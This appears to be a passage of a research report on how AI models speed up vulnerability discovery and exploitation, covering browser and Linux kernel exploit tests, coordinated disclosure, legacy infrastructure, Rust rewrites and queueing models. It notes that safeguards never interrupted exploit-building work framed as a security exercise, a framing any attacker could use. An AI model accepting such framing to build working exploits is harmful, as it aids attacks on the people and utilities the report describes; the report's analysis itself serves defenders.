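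Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, so the perfect score may not hold for later versions.

The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and the offline environment, and an attacker would have to pay some of that too. After that, keeping up with a browser that releases a new version every week would cost about $52,000 a year at $1,000 per version. An organised criminal group could afford this, but most individuals could not.

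The researchers spent about another $100,000 attacking Chrome without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. No provider's safeguards interrupted any of the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and an attacker could give the same description.

They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them into releases faster, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. Firefox and Chrome already release updates weekly, but an attacker who can build an attack in 12 to 48 hours still has several days to use it. However, fewer people can review private fixes, and outside reviewers might catch a wrong repair that passed the usual checks.

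### Can a flaw still be kept secret?

Coordinated disclosure works only if attackers don't learn about a flaw before the repair is ready. Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that AI agents weaken this protection because they need very little information. In August, Madhavapeddy, who maintains software for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, a library for web servers. The flaw could let outsiders read files that a website was not meant to share.

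Madhavapeddy asked an agent to search the affected code for that type of mistake. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related flaws. Madhavapeddy's agent also built an exploit that worked on a local test server in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly for review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, the maintainer's website began to receive requests that tried to exploit the same kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. That is plausible, but scanners constantly send websites this well-known type of request, so the timing could be a coincidence. The test with DeepSeek is better evidence because it shows directly how much an agent can do with a rough hint. An attacker might get a similar hint from a question on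 a mailing list or an odd change in a little-used branch of the code.

Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded 87% of the time when given the public description of each flaw, and 7% of the time without it. Newer models can find flaws on their own, but a description still saves them a long search.

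Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published fix before defenders see the official CVE record. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the maintainer of rclone, a tool for copying files to online storage, as saying that GitHub used to assign CVE identifiers to the project's flaws in two or three days but was taking three or four weeks by August. The maintainer therefore publishes fixes without one. An administrator who relies on CVE records may hear about such a flaw weeks after an attacker who reads the code.

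Linux developers often repair a flaw in the public code while telling only a closed list of security engineers why the change matters. In May 2026, a researcher saw one such fix, realised what it was for and published the flaw, according to *vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho, 2026). Others had noticed the change before that.

Some maintainers have considered no longer keeping flaws secret when AI tools find them. Stanley (2026), who handles security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote in April of being "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any such flaw. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued for refusing to keep such flaws secret if secrecy slows the repair. Several groups using language models had reported the same flaw while the first report was still secret, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it too.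 According to a post archived by Openwall (2026), the maintainers of the Linux kernel and three DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, are among those who seem to agree.

Others think the danger is exaggerated. Stanley's summary of the replies includes the objection that public models are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find a flaw with the same model is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that it had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack and that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. It also complained that OpenStack had made one serious flaw public, and said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. Projects that abandon secrecy could therefore receive fewer reports.

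The PHP flaws of October 2026 support both sides. Calif reported them on 11 August. Wiz independently discovered the first one on 19 August, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. Attack attempts began on 17 October, four days before the patch, so details had probably leaked by then. But OpenAI and its partners had already spent about two months preparing protections with the PHP maintainers. They would have had far less time if criminals, rather than Wiz, had been second to find the flaw.

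### Tests of the strongest models

OpenAI has since run a much larger test on the Linux kernel, which it described in *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026). Its automated system searches for flaws, confirms them, tries to exploit them and writes patches. In one run it identified 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948, each of which gave an ordinary account full control of a Linux computer. At least ten of the techniques were previously unknown, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

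*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) estimates that the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each exploited flaw. The run was partly a test on known flaws, because people were already discussing about a third of them in public (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). Human researchers checked the findings before sending them to the maintainers with proposed fixes.

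The run used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had exploited 166 flaws with the same set-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The almost sixfold increase therefore came from the model, though it may reflect both better searching and better exploitation. The ExploitGym test measures exploitation separately by telling a model which flaw to exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on it, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, a smaller but still substantial gain.

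An exploit is only one step in breaking into an organisation. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the whole process on a simulated company network. The network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. Both models in the title are general-purpose, and both took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. Eight months earlier, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended test network.

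The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. In a real company, security staff might notice the intruder and disconnect the affected machines.

The main results look like this side by side:

| Target | Model | Attacker's starting point | Successful attacks | Typical cost |
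|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Firefox versions | GLM 5.3 | Victim opens a web page | All six | $1,000 per version |
| 21 Windows patches | Claude Mythos Preview | Ordinary account on the computer | 8 | $2,000 per exploit |
| Linux kernel | GPT-6 Cyber | Ordinary account on the computer | 948 | $1,280 per exploit |
| Simulated company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | More access than intended | Every completed run | $168 |

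These costs show that model fees are no longer a serious obstacle to a well-funded attacker. The costs cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to tell which target was easiest.

Models have improved more clearly at exploiting flaws than at finding them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovery. Anthropic's Firefox results fit this pattern: Mythos could turn 14 patches into a crash, compared with 11 for Opus 4.8, and produced eight exploits, compared with two.

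Better tools for finding flaws help whoever uses them first, but better tools for writing exploits mostly help attackers. Defenders sometimes use an exploit to show that a flaw is serious, but they can usually repair the flaw without one. Most attackers can't yet use the strongest models without safeguards, but they can use open-weight models that way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

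### How quickly real attacks begin

Google's Mandiant tracks the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. Madhavapeddy quotes its latest figure as minus seven days, down from 63 days in 2018–19, which means that the first known attack now comes a week before the patch on average.

The average is easy to misread. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They use seven of them five days after the patch and the other three 35 days before it. The average is then

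(7 × 5 − 3 × 35) ÷ 10 = −7 days

Most of the attacks in this example came after the patch was released, so installing it faster could have stopped some of them. A few long-running zero-days pulled the average below zero. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked.

AI can't explain most of the fall in the average time to exploit, which had already dropped below zero in 2024, when models still did little of this work on their own. But some recent attacks look like the work of faster tools. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, about nine hours after its advisory appeared, when no exploit was public. For Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, the delay was 20 hours. These cases show that an attacker no longer needs weeks to turn a public description into an exploit, but not how common this speed is.

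### Few flaws are ever attacked

Attackers use only a small fraction of discovered flaws. Epoch AI's figures imply that the catalogue gained nearly 60,000 CVEs in the first eight months of 2026. The exploited flaws that Google's threat researchers logged over the same period would be about 0.2% of that total, and Zero Day Clock's longer list about 1.1%. These shares are rough because attackers may have used some older flaws in those months and may yet use more of the new ones.

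Cisco's Talos unit also found in October that the number of flaws known to be exploited was growing much more slowly than the number of published CVEs. Defenders find many of the new flaws and report them. An attacker who wants money needs only one way in, so 1,000 extra flaws in the same product may be worth little more than one.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall even as the number they exploit rises. If they exploited 100 out of 10,000 flaws one year and 137 out of 20,500 the next, the share would drop from 1% to about 0.7%, but defenders would have 37 more exploited flaws to deal with. The number of exploited flaws also does not show how many organisations were harmed, because attackers might use one flaw against a single embassy and another against 50,000 websites.

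In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered AI's effect on the frequency of attacks to be unknown. The effect is difficult to measure because investigators can rarely tell from an exploit whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, and victims don't notice or report every break-in. The stronger models of the following months make an increase more likely, but counts of exploited flaws don't show how much of any change is due to AI.

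### What slows attackers down

Attackers who can use old flaws have less need for new ones. Verizon found that about 8% of known exploited flaws were still unpatched after a year. If 100,000 organisations used the same document archive and 8% of them left a flaw in it unpatched for a year, an attacker with an exploit for that flaw could still break into 8,000. Paying for a new exploit makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to reach a particular victim that patches quickly, or many victims before they patch.

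Attackers also still need skill, though less than before. Xiao and colleagues consider exploit writing the step that most depended on scarce experts, and models can now do much of it. Attackers must still find vulnerable machines, move through the victim's network and turn stolen access into money. AISI's test suggests that models can handle more of the movement through the network, at least when nobody is trying to stop them.

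Detection slows some kinds of attack more than others. An agent writing a browser exploit can crash its own copy of Firefox hundreds of times without anyone noticing, as GLM 5.3 could in the offline tests, but an agent exploring a company's network has to make at least some of its mistakes on the live network, where each failed login or crashed server may set off an alarm. Having no defenders therefore probably affected AISI's results more than it would have affected Epoch AI's.

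Attackers avoid most of the delays that hold up a repair. Nobody has to review an exploit, adapt it to older versions or wait for a maintenance window before using it. An exploit can also be much less reliable than a repair. If it worked on only one machine in five, an attacker who tried it on 10,000 vulnerable machines would still break into 2,000, whereas a mail program's update that failed on one computer in five would be a disaster for the company that released it.

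Some attackers do need to be careful. A spy who wants to read the hospital's records for months must avoid crashing the archive, because the staff would investigate. A criminal demanding a ransom has less reason to be careful, since shutting down the archive may be the goal of the attack.

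## Old systems that are slow or impossible to patch

Attackers will lose that way in once the hospital installs the caption fix on a maintenance Sunday. Other machines run with known flaws for years because no fix exists or their owners can't install it. Udinmwen's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (2026) measures the problem in one industry. The percentage counts flaws, so it doesn't show what share of the equipment is vulnerable.

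A legacy system is old hardware or software that is still in use but is hard to update or lacks supplier support. Some legacy systems control pumps and power plants, so a failed update can do as much damage as an attack.

### Why a fix may never reach the machine

Suppose a water utility serves a town of 8,000 people. In 2016 it installed a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads the water level in a tower and switches a pump on and off. The utility expects the controller to last until 2031. In November 2026 a researcher publishes a flaw in the web page where staff change the controller's settings. The page copies the user name into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits, so anyone who can open the page can take over the controller.

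The manufacturer stopped updating this model in 2024. It sells a newer one without the flaw and has no plans to fix the old one. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the source code might have been lost. A specialist could still alter the machine code inside the controller, but that is slow and easy to get wrong.

Even if a fix existed, the controller couldn't download it. A technician would have to drive to the pumping station, connect a laptop and run the pump by hand during the update. The utility has no spare controller, so a failed update could leave the town short of water. Cybersecurity Dive reports that infrastructure operators often struggle to test patches because their equipment is heavily customised.

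Safety rules add another delay in some industries. An assessor may have approved one exact version of the software in a train or an aircraft, and changing a single line can mean repeating part of the assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't usually need to review a change to a medical device that only improves security, but the manufacturer still has to test the change, and the hospital has to take the device away from patients to install it. Waiting to install a patch is dangerous too. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US government's health research agency ARPA-H, links ransomware attacks on hospitals to diverted patients and worse medical outcomes.

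Home routers are simpler to update, but nobody is responsible for doing it. The manufacturer stops issuing updates after some years, but the router keeps working, so its owner has no reason to think about it. Businesses have similar devices at the edge of their networks. British and US agencies warned in a February 2026 fact sheet, published on the FBI's cybercrime reporting site, IC3, that state-backed attackers were breaking into networks through unsupported routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways.

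### Sixty-year-old software on new hardware

The best official figures on old government systems come from *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise, scored the 69 they named, and picked out the 11 worst. Those 11 cost about $754 million a year to run, and seven have known vulnerabilities that the agencies can't remove without modernising the system.

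| What the system does | Age in years | Age of oldest hardware | Fully supported by suppliers | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 | 2 years | Yes | No plan |
| Processes taxes | 51 | 6 months | Yes | No complete timetable |
| Monitors radiation | 51 | 16 years | No | December 2028 |
| Manages aeronautical information | 31 | 16 years | No | 2030 |
| Runs certain dams and power plants | 23 | 23 years | No | August 2027 |

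A system's age is a poor predictor of whether an agency can patch it. The defence system is the oldest of the 11, yet its suppliers still support it. The youngest, which runs dams and power plants, has no supplier support for any of its hardware or software. The tax system runs old code on almost new machines, which shows that an organisation can replace its computers several times without replacing the code.

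Because agencies nominated their worst systems, the 11 systems aren't typical of government software. In a broader count at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, GAO found in January 2023 that a third of applications were legacy systems and some software was 15 versions behind. Many banks also still run programs in COBOL, the 1950s language used in much of the tax software, but GAO's review doesn't cover them.

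Agencies replace old systems slowly even when they have money and a plan. By February 2025, they had replaced three of the ten systems that GAO considered most urgent in 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration takes more than 12 years on average to complete its air traffic control modernisations. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its medical records before starting a fourth in 2017. It then paused the fourth for a time because clinicians and patients found the new system inadequate.

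### Protecting a controller without a patch

The water utility can't repair its controller, but it can make the flaw harder to reach. First it has to find out who can open the settings page. Udinmwen reports that hundreds of US water controllers are open to the internet, and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. Suppose a contractor did this here in 2019, fitting a mobile-phone modem so that the company could check the pump from its office. Unplugging the modem would take five minutes and shut out nearly everyone who could have used the flaw.

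The utility then separates the pump network from the office network, because a clerk who opened a malicious attachment could otherwise give an attacker a route to the pump. Some owners go further and cut every connection. One federal agency told GAO that it does this with components that can't receive updates.

If the operator's workstation still needs to reach the controller, a firewall between them can block all other computers. It can also reject any request to the settings page with a user name longer than 32 characters, which makes up for the missing length check without changing the controller. Better still, staff can switch off the settings page and make changes on the controller's keypad.

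| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging the modem | Strangers on the internet | Anyone already inside the utility's network |
| Separating the networks | An intruder on an office computer | Infected laptops and USB sticks that people bring to the station |
| Filtering traffic | Overlong user names and unapproved computers | An attacker who controls the approved workstation, and flaws the filter has no rule for |
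| Switching off the settings page | Every flaw in that page | Flaws in the controller's other functions |
| Replacing the controller | Flaws found only in the old model | Flaws in the new model |

Many industrial controllers also accept commands without a password, because their designers assumed that only trusted machines would be connected. An attacker who takes over a connected workstation may therefore be able to control these devices without exploiting a flaw in them.

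These protections may not last. Without the modem, someone has to drive to the station whenever the pump malfunctions at night, and after a few years a new employee may plug the modem back in. The utility needs to check regularly for new connections, which is difficult if its only technician also repairs the pipes.

Attackers have already reached water systems like this one. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on US utilities in August 2026. Officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water, but the disruption was limited. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and knowledge an attacker needs but had not fundamentally changed how attackers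 get in. If so, unplugging a modem still works against an attacker who uses AI.

The August attacks don't show how much AI could help a beginner. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that found Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Such equipment used to be obscure enough to discourage many attackers, but experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said this protection is disappearing. They also expect AI to help defenders secure the equipment.

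A small utility is unlikely to do all this work without help. Sabin notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. For the controller in our example, a few days of a visiting engineer's time would probably help more than another written warning.

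### Retiring equipment early

In some cases it makes sense to replace a machine before it wears out. Suppose a water utility's new controller costs $60,000, including programming and testing, and lasts 15 years, which works out to $4,000 a year. If the utility replaces its old controller in 2026 instead of 2031, it gives up five years of service worth about $20,000. That may be worth paying to remove a flaw that could cut off a town's water, but the utility has to find the full $60,000 in 2026.

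In February 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list the ones they owned. They have a year to replace those already past their end-of-support dates and 18 months to deal with the rest. The directive doesn't apply to households or town water utilities.

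### Rewriting old code in a safer language

If the manufacturer reused its 2016 software in a new controller, the new settings page has the same missing check. One lasting remedy is to rewrite the software in a memory-safe language such as Rust. If a Rust program tries to copy 4,000 bytes into a space for 64, it stops instead of overwriting the neighbouring memory. The Rust compiler also rejects many other memory errors before the program runs. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of vulnerabilities in major programs such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors. Rust doesn't prevent logic errors, so a Rust version of the scan library could still open protected files without a password.

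Wallach runs DARPA's TRACTOR programme. According to its *TRACTOR* page, the programme aims to automatically translate C, the language of much old software, into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. Six teams started work in June 2025. The programme deals only with C, so it won't help with tax systems written in COBOL.

The largest public example so far comes from outside the programme. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust from Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. In May 2026, Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once and within 11 days had a Rust version that passed all of Bun's tests. The model fees would have been about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used an Anthropic model that had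 not yet been released.

For comparison, Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of old code, or $1,000 a line. AI doesn't account for most of that gap. Sumner thinks three engineers could have ported Bun by hand in a year, which at $200,000 each comes to about $1.12 a line. The industry figure presumably covers older, messier code and a lot of work besides rewriting, such as testing, certification and installation.

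### Testing the new version

Bun was unusually easy to test. Its tests, about 60,000 in total, made more than a million individual checks and were written in a language that worked with both the old and new versions. At least two other copies of Claude also checked every change for mistakes. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and the team ran 11 rounds of security review after adopting the new code.

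One of the regressions shows how Rust helps. The old code could write just past the end of a list, but only after handling millions of file names. The port copied this mistake and accidentally set a much lower limit, which large projects reached. The Rust version stopped with an error, where the old Mac and Linux versions would have written over other memory. Stopping is better in a developer's tool, but a pump controller that stops could leave a town without water, so its designers also need to decide what the pump does when the software fails.

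About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check. Automatic translators can easily overuse these blocks. *Translator vs. Challenger* (2026) tested several translators on 100 C projects. The best of the AI-based tools that aimed for safe code got 88% of projects to compile and 69% to pass their tests, using a small model. Tools that first translated the code into unsafe Rust reached up to 98% on both measures, but kept much of the danger that the translation was meant to remove.

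Old programs often lack good tests, and their only complete specification may be the code itself. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) compared the published output of 11 AI translators with the original programs by running both on the same inputs. All 11 had released faulty translations. Of 160 defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. In one case, a command that should have printed the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

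The translators' own checks had approved 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. One compression program had reportedly passed a million random tests, all on files of at least ten characters, but it failed on an empty file. These tools were research projects, and most of the defects weren't necessarily security flaws. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a utility would still need evidence that its new controller software fills the tower as the old software did.

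AI can write missing tests by recording what the old program does, but those tests also preserve the program's errors. TRACTOR's evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory faced this problem. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), they normally count a translation as correct if it gives the same output as the compiled C program on every test. They judge safety separately, and not by automatic measures alone. In one translation, someone had to read the code to notice that an unsafe version of a function did all the work and never called the safe version alongside it.

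Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside, because hand-written ones arguably cause 80% of C and C++ vulnerabilities. That figure is rough, but the advice makes sense. The scan library's maintainer could rewrite the few thousand lines that read files and keep the rest in C, so there would be much less new behaviour to check than after a full rewrite.

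### Certifying and installing it

Even when translation is cheap, the translated code still has to be certified. Several companies now sell Rust tools that meet a safety standard for cars, and Wallach reports plans for versions that meet standards for aircraft, trains and spacecraft. These tools remove one obstacle, but manufacturers still have to show that each finished product is safe. Okhravi and colleagues list certification as one reason large-scale rewrites have so far been impractical.

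The Rust version of Bun was easy to install because Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude Code and can send updates over the internet. In July 2026 Willison found the Rust version inside Claude Code and concluded that it was already running on millions of devices before Bun's next regular release. If the controller's manufacturer translated its software just as quickly, a technician would still have to visit every pumping station to install it.

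| Stage | Bun | Water controller in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 11 days, $165,000 in model fees | Similar methods could work if the manufacturer still has the source code |
| Testing | Large test suite already available | Tests on real pumps, valves and sensors |
| Certifying | None needed | Depends on the product and the country |
| Installing | Online updates | A visit to each site |

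AI has reduced the cost of the first stage most. For equipment like the controller, whether a rewrite is worthwhile probably depends on the other three stages.

### Does finding flaws harm people who can't fix them?

The researcher's discovery could seem purely harmful to the water utility. Perhaps nobody knew about the flaw before November 2026, but now any attacker can read about it, and the utility can't install a fix. If AI tools find thousands more flaws in old equipment, the tools may help attackers more than owners.

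Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group advises projects to search all their existing code with AI before attackers do, especially if the code is public. But he also warns that some projects can't get updates to their users in a reasonable time. People usually defend searching for flaws by arguing that attackers would have found them anyway. For those users, that argument is convincing only if they can do something useful when warned about a flaw.

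Rescorla's test for publishing a repair also works here, with disconnection in place of the update. Suppose 300 utilities have this controller connected to the internet. If the researcher publishes the flaw, 200 of them disconnect it in time and attackers break into the other 100. If the researcher says nothing and attackers find the flaw themselves, they break into all 300. Publishing leads to fewer break-ins if the chance of attackers finding the flaw themselves is more than one in three. If only 30 utilities would disconnect in time, that chance has to be above 90%.

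AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in an old system, which is a reason to publish it. But AI also speeds up the writing of exploits, so owners have less time to disconnect the system after the flaw is published. A small utility whose staff read security notices once a month would probably disconnect too late.

The reply is strongest for common software that anyone can download and search, and weaker for rare equipment. An expert Sabin interviewed said attackers used to need the device itself, or long study of its manuals, before they could attack it. AI has made that work easier, but an attacker may still need a copy of the controller's software, which the manufacturer may never have published.

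New flaws matter most for controllers with partial protection, such as one behind a filter that lets a few requests through. For the most exposed machines, one more flaw may make little difference. If a controller is on the open internet with its factory password, an attacker doesn't need a flaw in its settings page, and Udinmwen reports that hackers aren't using complex bugs to get into US water systems. A completely isolated controller is hard to attack even with a published flaw.

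Sometimes a flaw can't be kept secret without harming other people. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Team Atlanta found flaws in U-Boot, open-source software that starts up many kinds of embedded devices. If its maintainers publish a fix, they also show attackers what is wrong with devices that don't receive updates, but withholding it would leave everyone vulnerable to protect owners who may never be able to install it.

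When a flaw affects only one old product, coordinated disclosure can help even without a patch, by delaying the public notice until owners have had time to disconnect their controllers or switch off the settings page. This depends on someone knowing who the owners are. A manufacturer that stopped supporting the controller in 2024 may no longer have a list, and a utility may not know which model it has until someone opens the cabinet and reads the label.

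## A model of discovery, repair and exploitation

The owner of an unsupported controller can learn about a flaw but can't repair it. Many software teams have a milder form of this problem, because they receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix them. Whether faster discovery makes these teams safer depends on how many flaws there are, how quickly the team repairs them and how soon attackers can use them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) relates these quantities in a set of equations, and a slightly simpler version is short enough to work through by hand.

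### The equations

Let U be the number of undiscovered flaws in a company's software and B the number of flaws reported but not yet fixed. Programmers add η flaws a month. Defenders find λU flaws a month, so they find more when more are undiscovered. Each discovery moves a flaw from U to B, where it stays until someone repairs it. The team's fixing capacity, the most it can repair in a month, is μ flaws.

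change in U per month = η − λU

change in B per month = λU − μ, while reports are waiting

When no reports are waiting and arrivals are below μ, the team fixes each new report as it comes in, and B stays at zero. Faghani's version sets repairs at the smaller of B and μ, which always leaves a small working queue. It also accounts for flaws that disappear when someone deletes or rewrites the code.

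AI multiplies λ, which causes a burst of reports at first because the old code contains flaws that built up over years. As U falls, discoveries slow until defenders find flaws only as fast as programmers add them, and U settles at η ÷ λ. A better search tool therefore leaves fewer flaws undiscovered, but in the long run the team still receives η reports a month. The team can keep up permanently only if μ is greater than η.

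### Searching four times as fast

Suppose a company has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, adds 10 a month and can repair 50 a month. Every report is valid.

With λ = 0.05, defenders at first find 50 flaws a month, as many as the team can repair. Discoveries then decline, so no reports pile up. But about 639 flaws are still undiscovered after a year.

An AI tool now raises λ to 0.2. The number of undiscovered flaws after t months is

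U(t) = 50 + 950e^(−0.2t)

Reports at first arrive at 200 a month, four times the fixing capacity, and the queue is

B(t) = 950(1 − e^(−0.2t)) − 40t

The queue peaks near 438 in month 8, when arrivals have fallen to 50 a month, and clears after about 23.5 months. If the team handles reports in order, one that arrives at the peak waits almost nine months. Doubling the fixing capacity to 100 cuts the peak to about 164 and the clearing time to about 8.7 months.

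| | Slow search, 50 repairs a month | Fast search, 50 repairs a month | Fast search, 100 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered flaws after a year | 639 | 136 | 136 |
| Unfixed reports after a year | 0 | 384 | 0 |
| Total after a year | 639 | 520 | 136 |
| Peak queue | 0 | 438 | 164 |

With the same 50 repairs a month, the faster search reduces the total by only 19% in the first year. The faster search keeps the repair team fully occupied, whereas the slow search gradually leaves it short of work. The company gets most of the possible gain only if it also repairs faster.

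These results depend heavily on the size of the pool. If the company started with 10,000 undiscovered flaws, the fast search would produce a queue of nearly 9,000, and clearing it at 50 repairs a month would take about 21 years. If AI-written code raised η, the rate of new flaws, from 10 to 60 a month, the team would never catch up, however few old flaws there were.

### The attackers' clock

A waiting report does no harm until an attacker can use the flaw. Faghani measures the dangerous period as

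exposure = time to repair − time to exploit

or zero if the repair comes first. Suppose a repair takes 90 days and attackers need 60 days to build an exploit. The flaw is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the exposure rises to 85 days, although the defenders are no slower than before. Halving the repair time to 45 days would bring it down to 40.

Attackers may need less than five days. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents and was running code on a victim's system in under four hours.

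A long queue can also make a team worse at choosing what to fix first. In Faghani's equations, the quality of triage falls once reports exceed the team's capacity to assess them. With one plausible setting, receiving twice as many reports as the team can assess would halve that quality and double the exposure. The equations count only valid reports, so they leave out the time people spend on false ones.

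The model also treats undiscovered flaws as harmless. Exposure begins when a defender finds a flaw, so more discovery tends to mean more risk almost by assumption. Real attackers can find flaws themselves, so a fair comparison has to count the danger that early discovery removes.

A flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month. In the first year of the worked example, the slow search leaves about 9,620 flaw-months of undiscovered flaws. The fast search cuts this by 4,700, to about 4,920, but adds 4,200 flaw-months of reported flaws waiting for repair. If a reported flaw is more than 1.12 times as likely to be attacked in a given month as an undiscovered one, the fast search leads to more attacks that year, even though the total number of flaws is lower throughout.

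The fast search compares better over time, because the slow search keeps leaving flaws for attackers to find. Over two years, reported flaws would have to be about 1.5 times as dangerous for the fast search to do harm. Doubling the fixing capacity helps much more, since reported flaws would then have to be five times as dangerous for the fast search to increase attacks in the first year.

A reported flaw may be hardly more dangerous than an undiscovered one if the report stays secret. Most of the extra danger comes in the last stage, the patch gap, which the two equations leave out. If machines install repairs at a constant rate, Verizon's half-life of 55 days implies that a vulnerable machine waits an average of 2.6 months for a repair. A team that publishes 50 repairs a month would then have the equivalent of about 130 flaws that are public but not yet patched anywhere. Publishing 100 a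 month would raise that to about 250 before the queue cleared. Doubling the fixing capacity without speeding up installation therefore moves some flaws from the queue into the patch gap, where they are more dangerous.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a 2022 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, modelled this last stage. It estimated that installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%. CSET expected little benefit from writing patches faster, because about 80% of vulnerabilities already had a patch on the day they became public. It called its models highly uncertain, and its figures predate the surge in vulnerability reports that maintainers now face.

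### More repairs or separate networks

Faghani also simulated an attacker breaking into one of 260 connected systems and moving to others. Unfixed reports made each system easier to take over. As in an epidemic, a break-in spreads if compromised systems infect others faster than staff can isolate them. When the queue of unfixed reports is longer, a break-in can spread with less contact between systems.

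Faghani compared doubling the fixing capacity with weakening the connections between systems by 60%, when discovery was eight times faster than normal. The water utility weakened such connections when it separated its pump network from its office. The network in this test had a few heavily connected hubs. The risk score measures how much of the network the attacker ended up controlling, weighted by importance.

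| Defence | Unfixed reports per system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled fixing capacity | 0.33 | 0.657 |
| Weaker connections | 0.88 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.623 |

Doubling the fixing capacity worked better than weakening the connections, and doing both was only slightly better than doubling capacity alone. According to the paper's abstract, separation can be more effective than faster repair in networks with hubs, but the paper's own result for such a network was the opposite.

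The simulation probably understates the value of separation. Attackers reached a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within about two and a half of the 70 time steps in every scenario shown here, and defenders cannot recover a compromised system in the model. When attackers can break into most systems directly through each system's own flaws, the connections between systems hardly matter. Separation should help more where attackers have only one or two ways in, as they often do in practice. The comparison also ignores cost, and Faghani chose the settings instead of measuring them in a real company.

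### When both sides get faster

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether anything changes when AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally. It models flaws as a queue, which a flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it.
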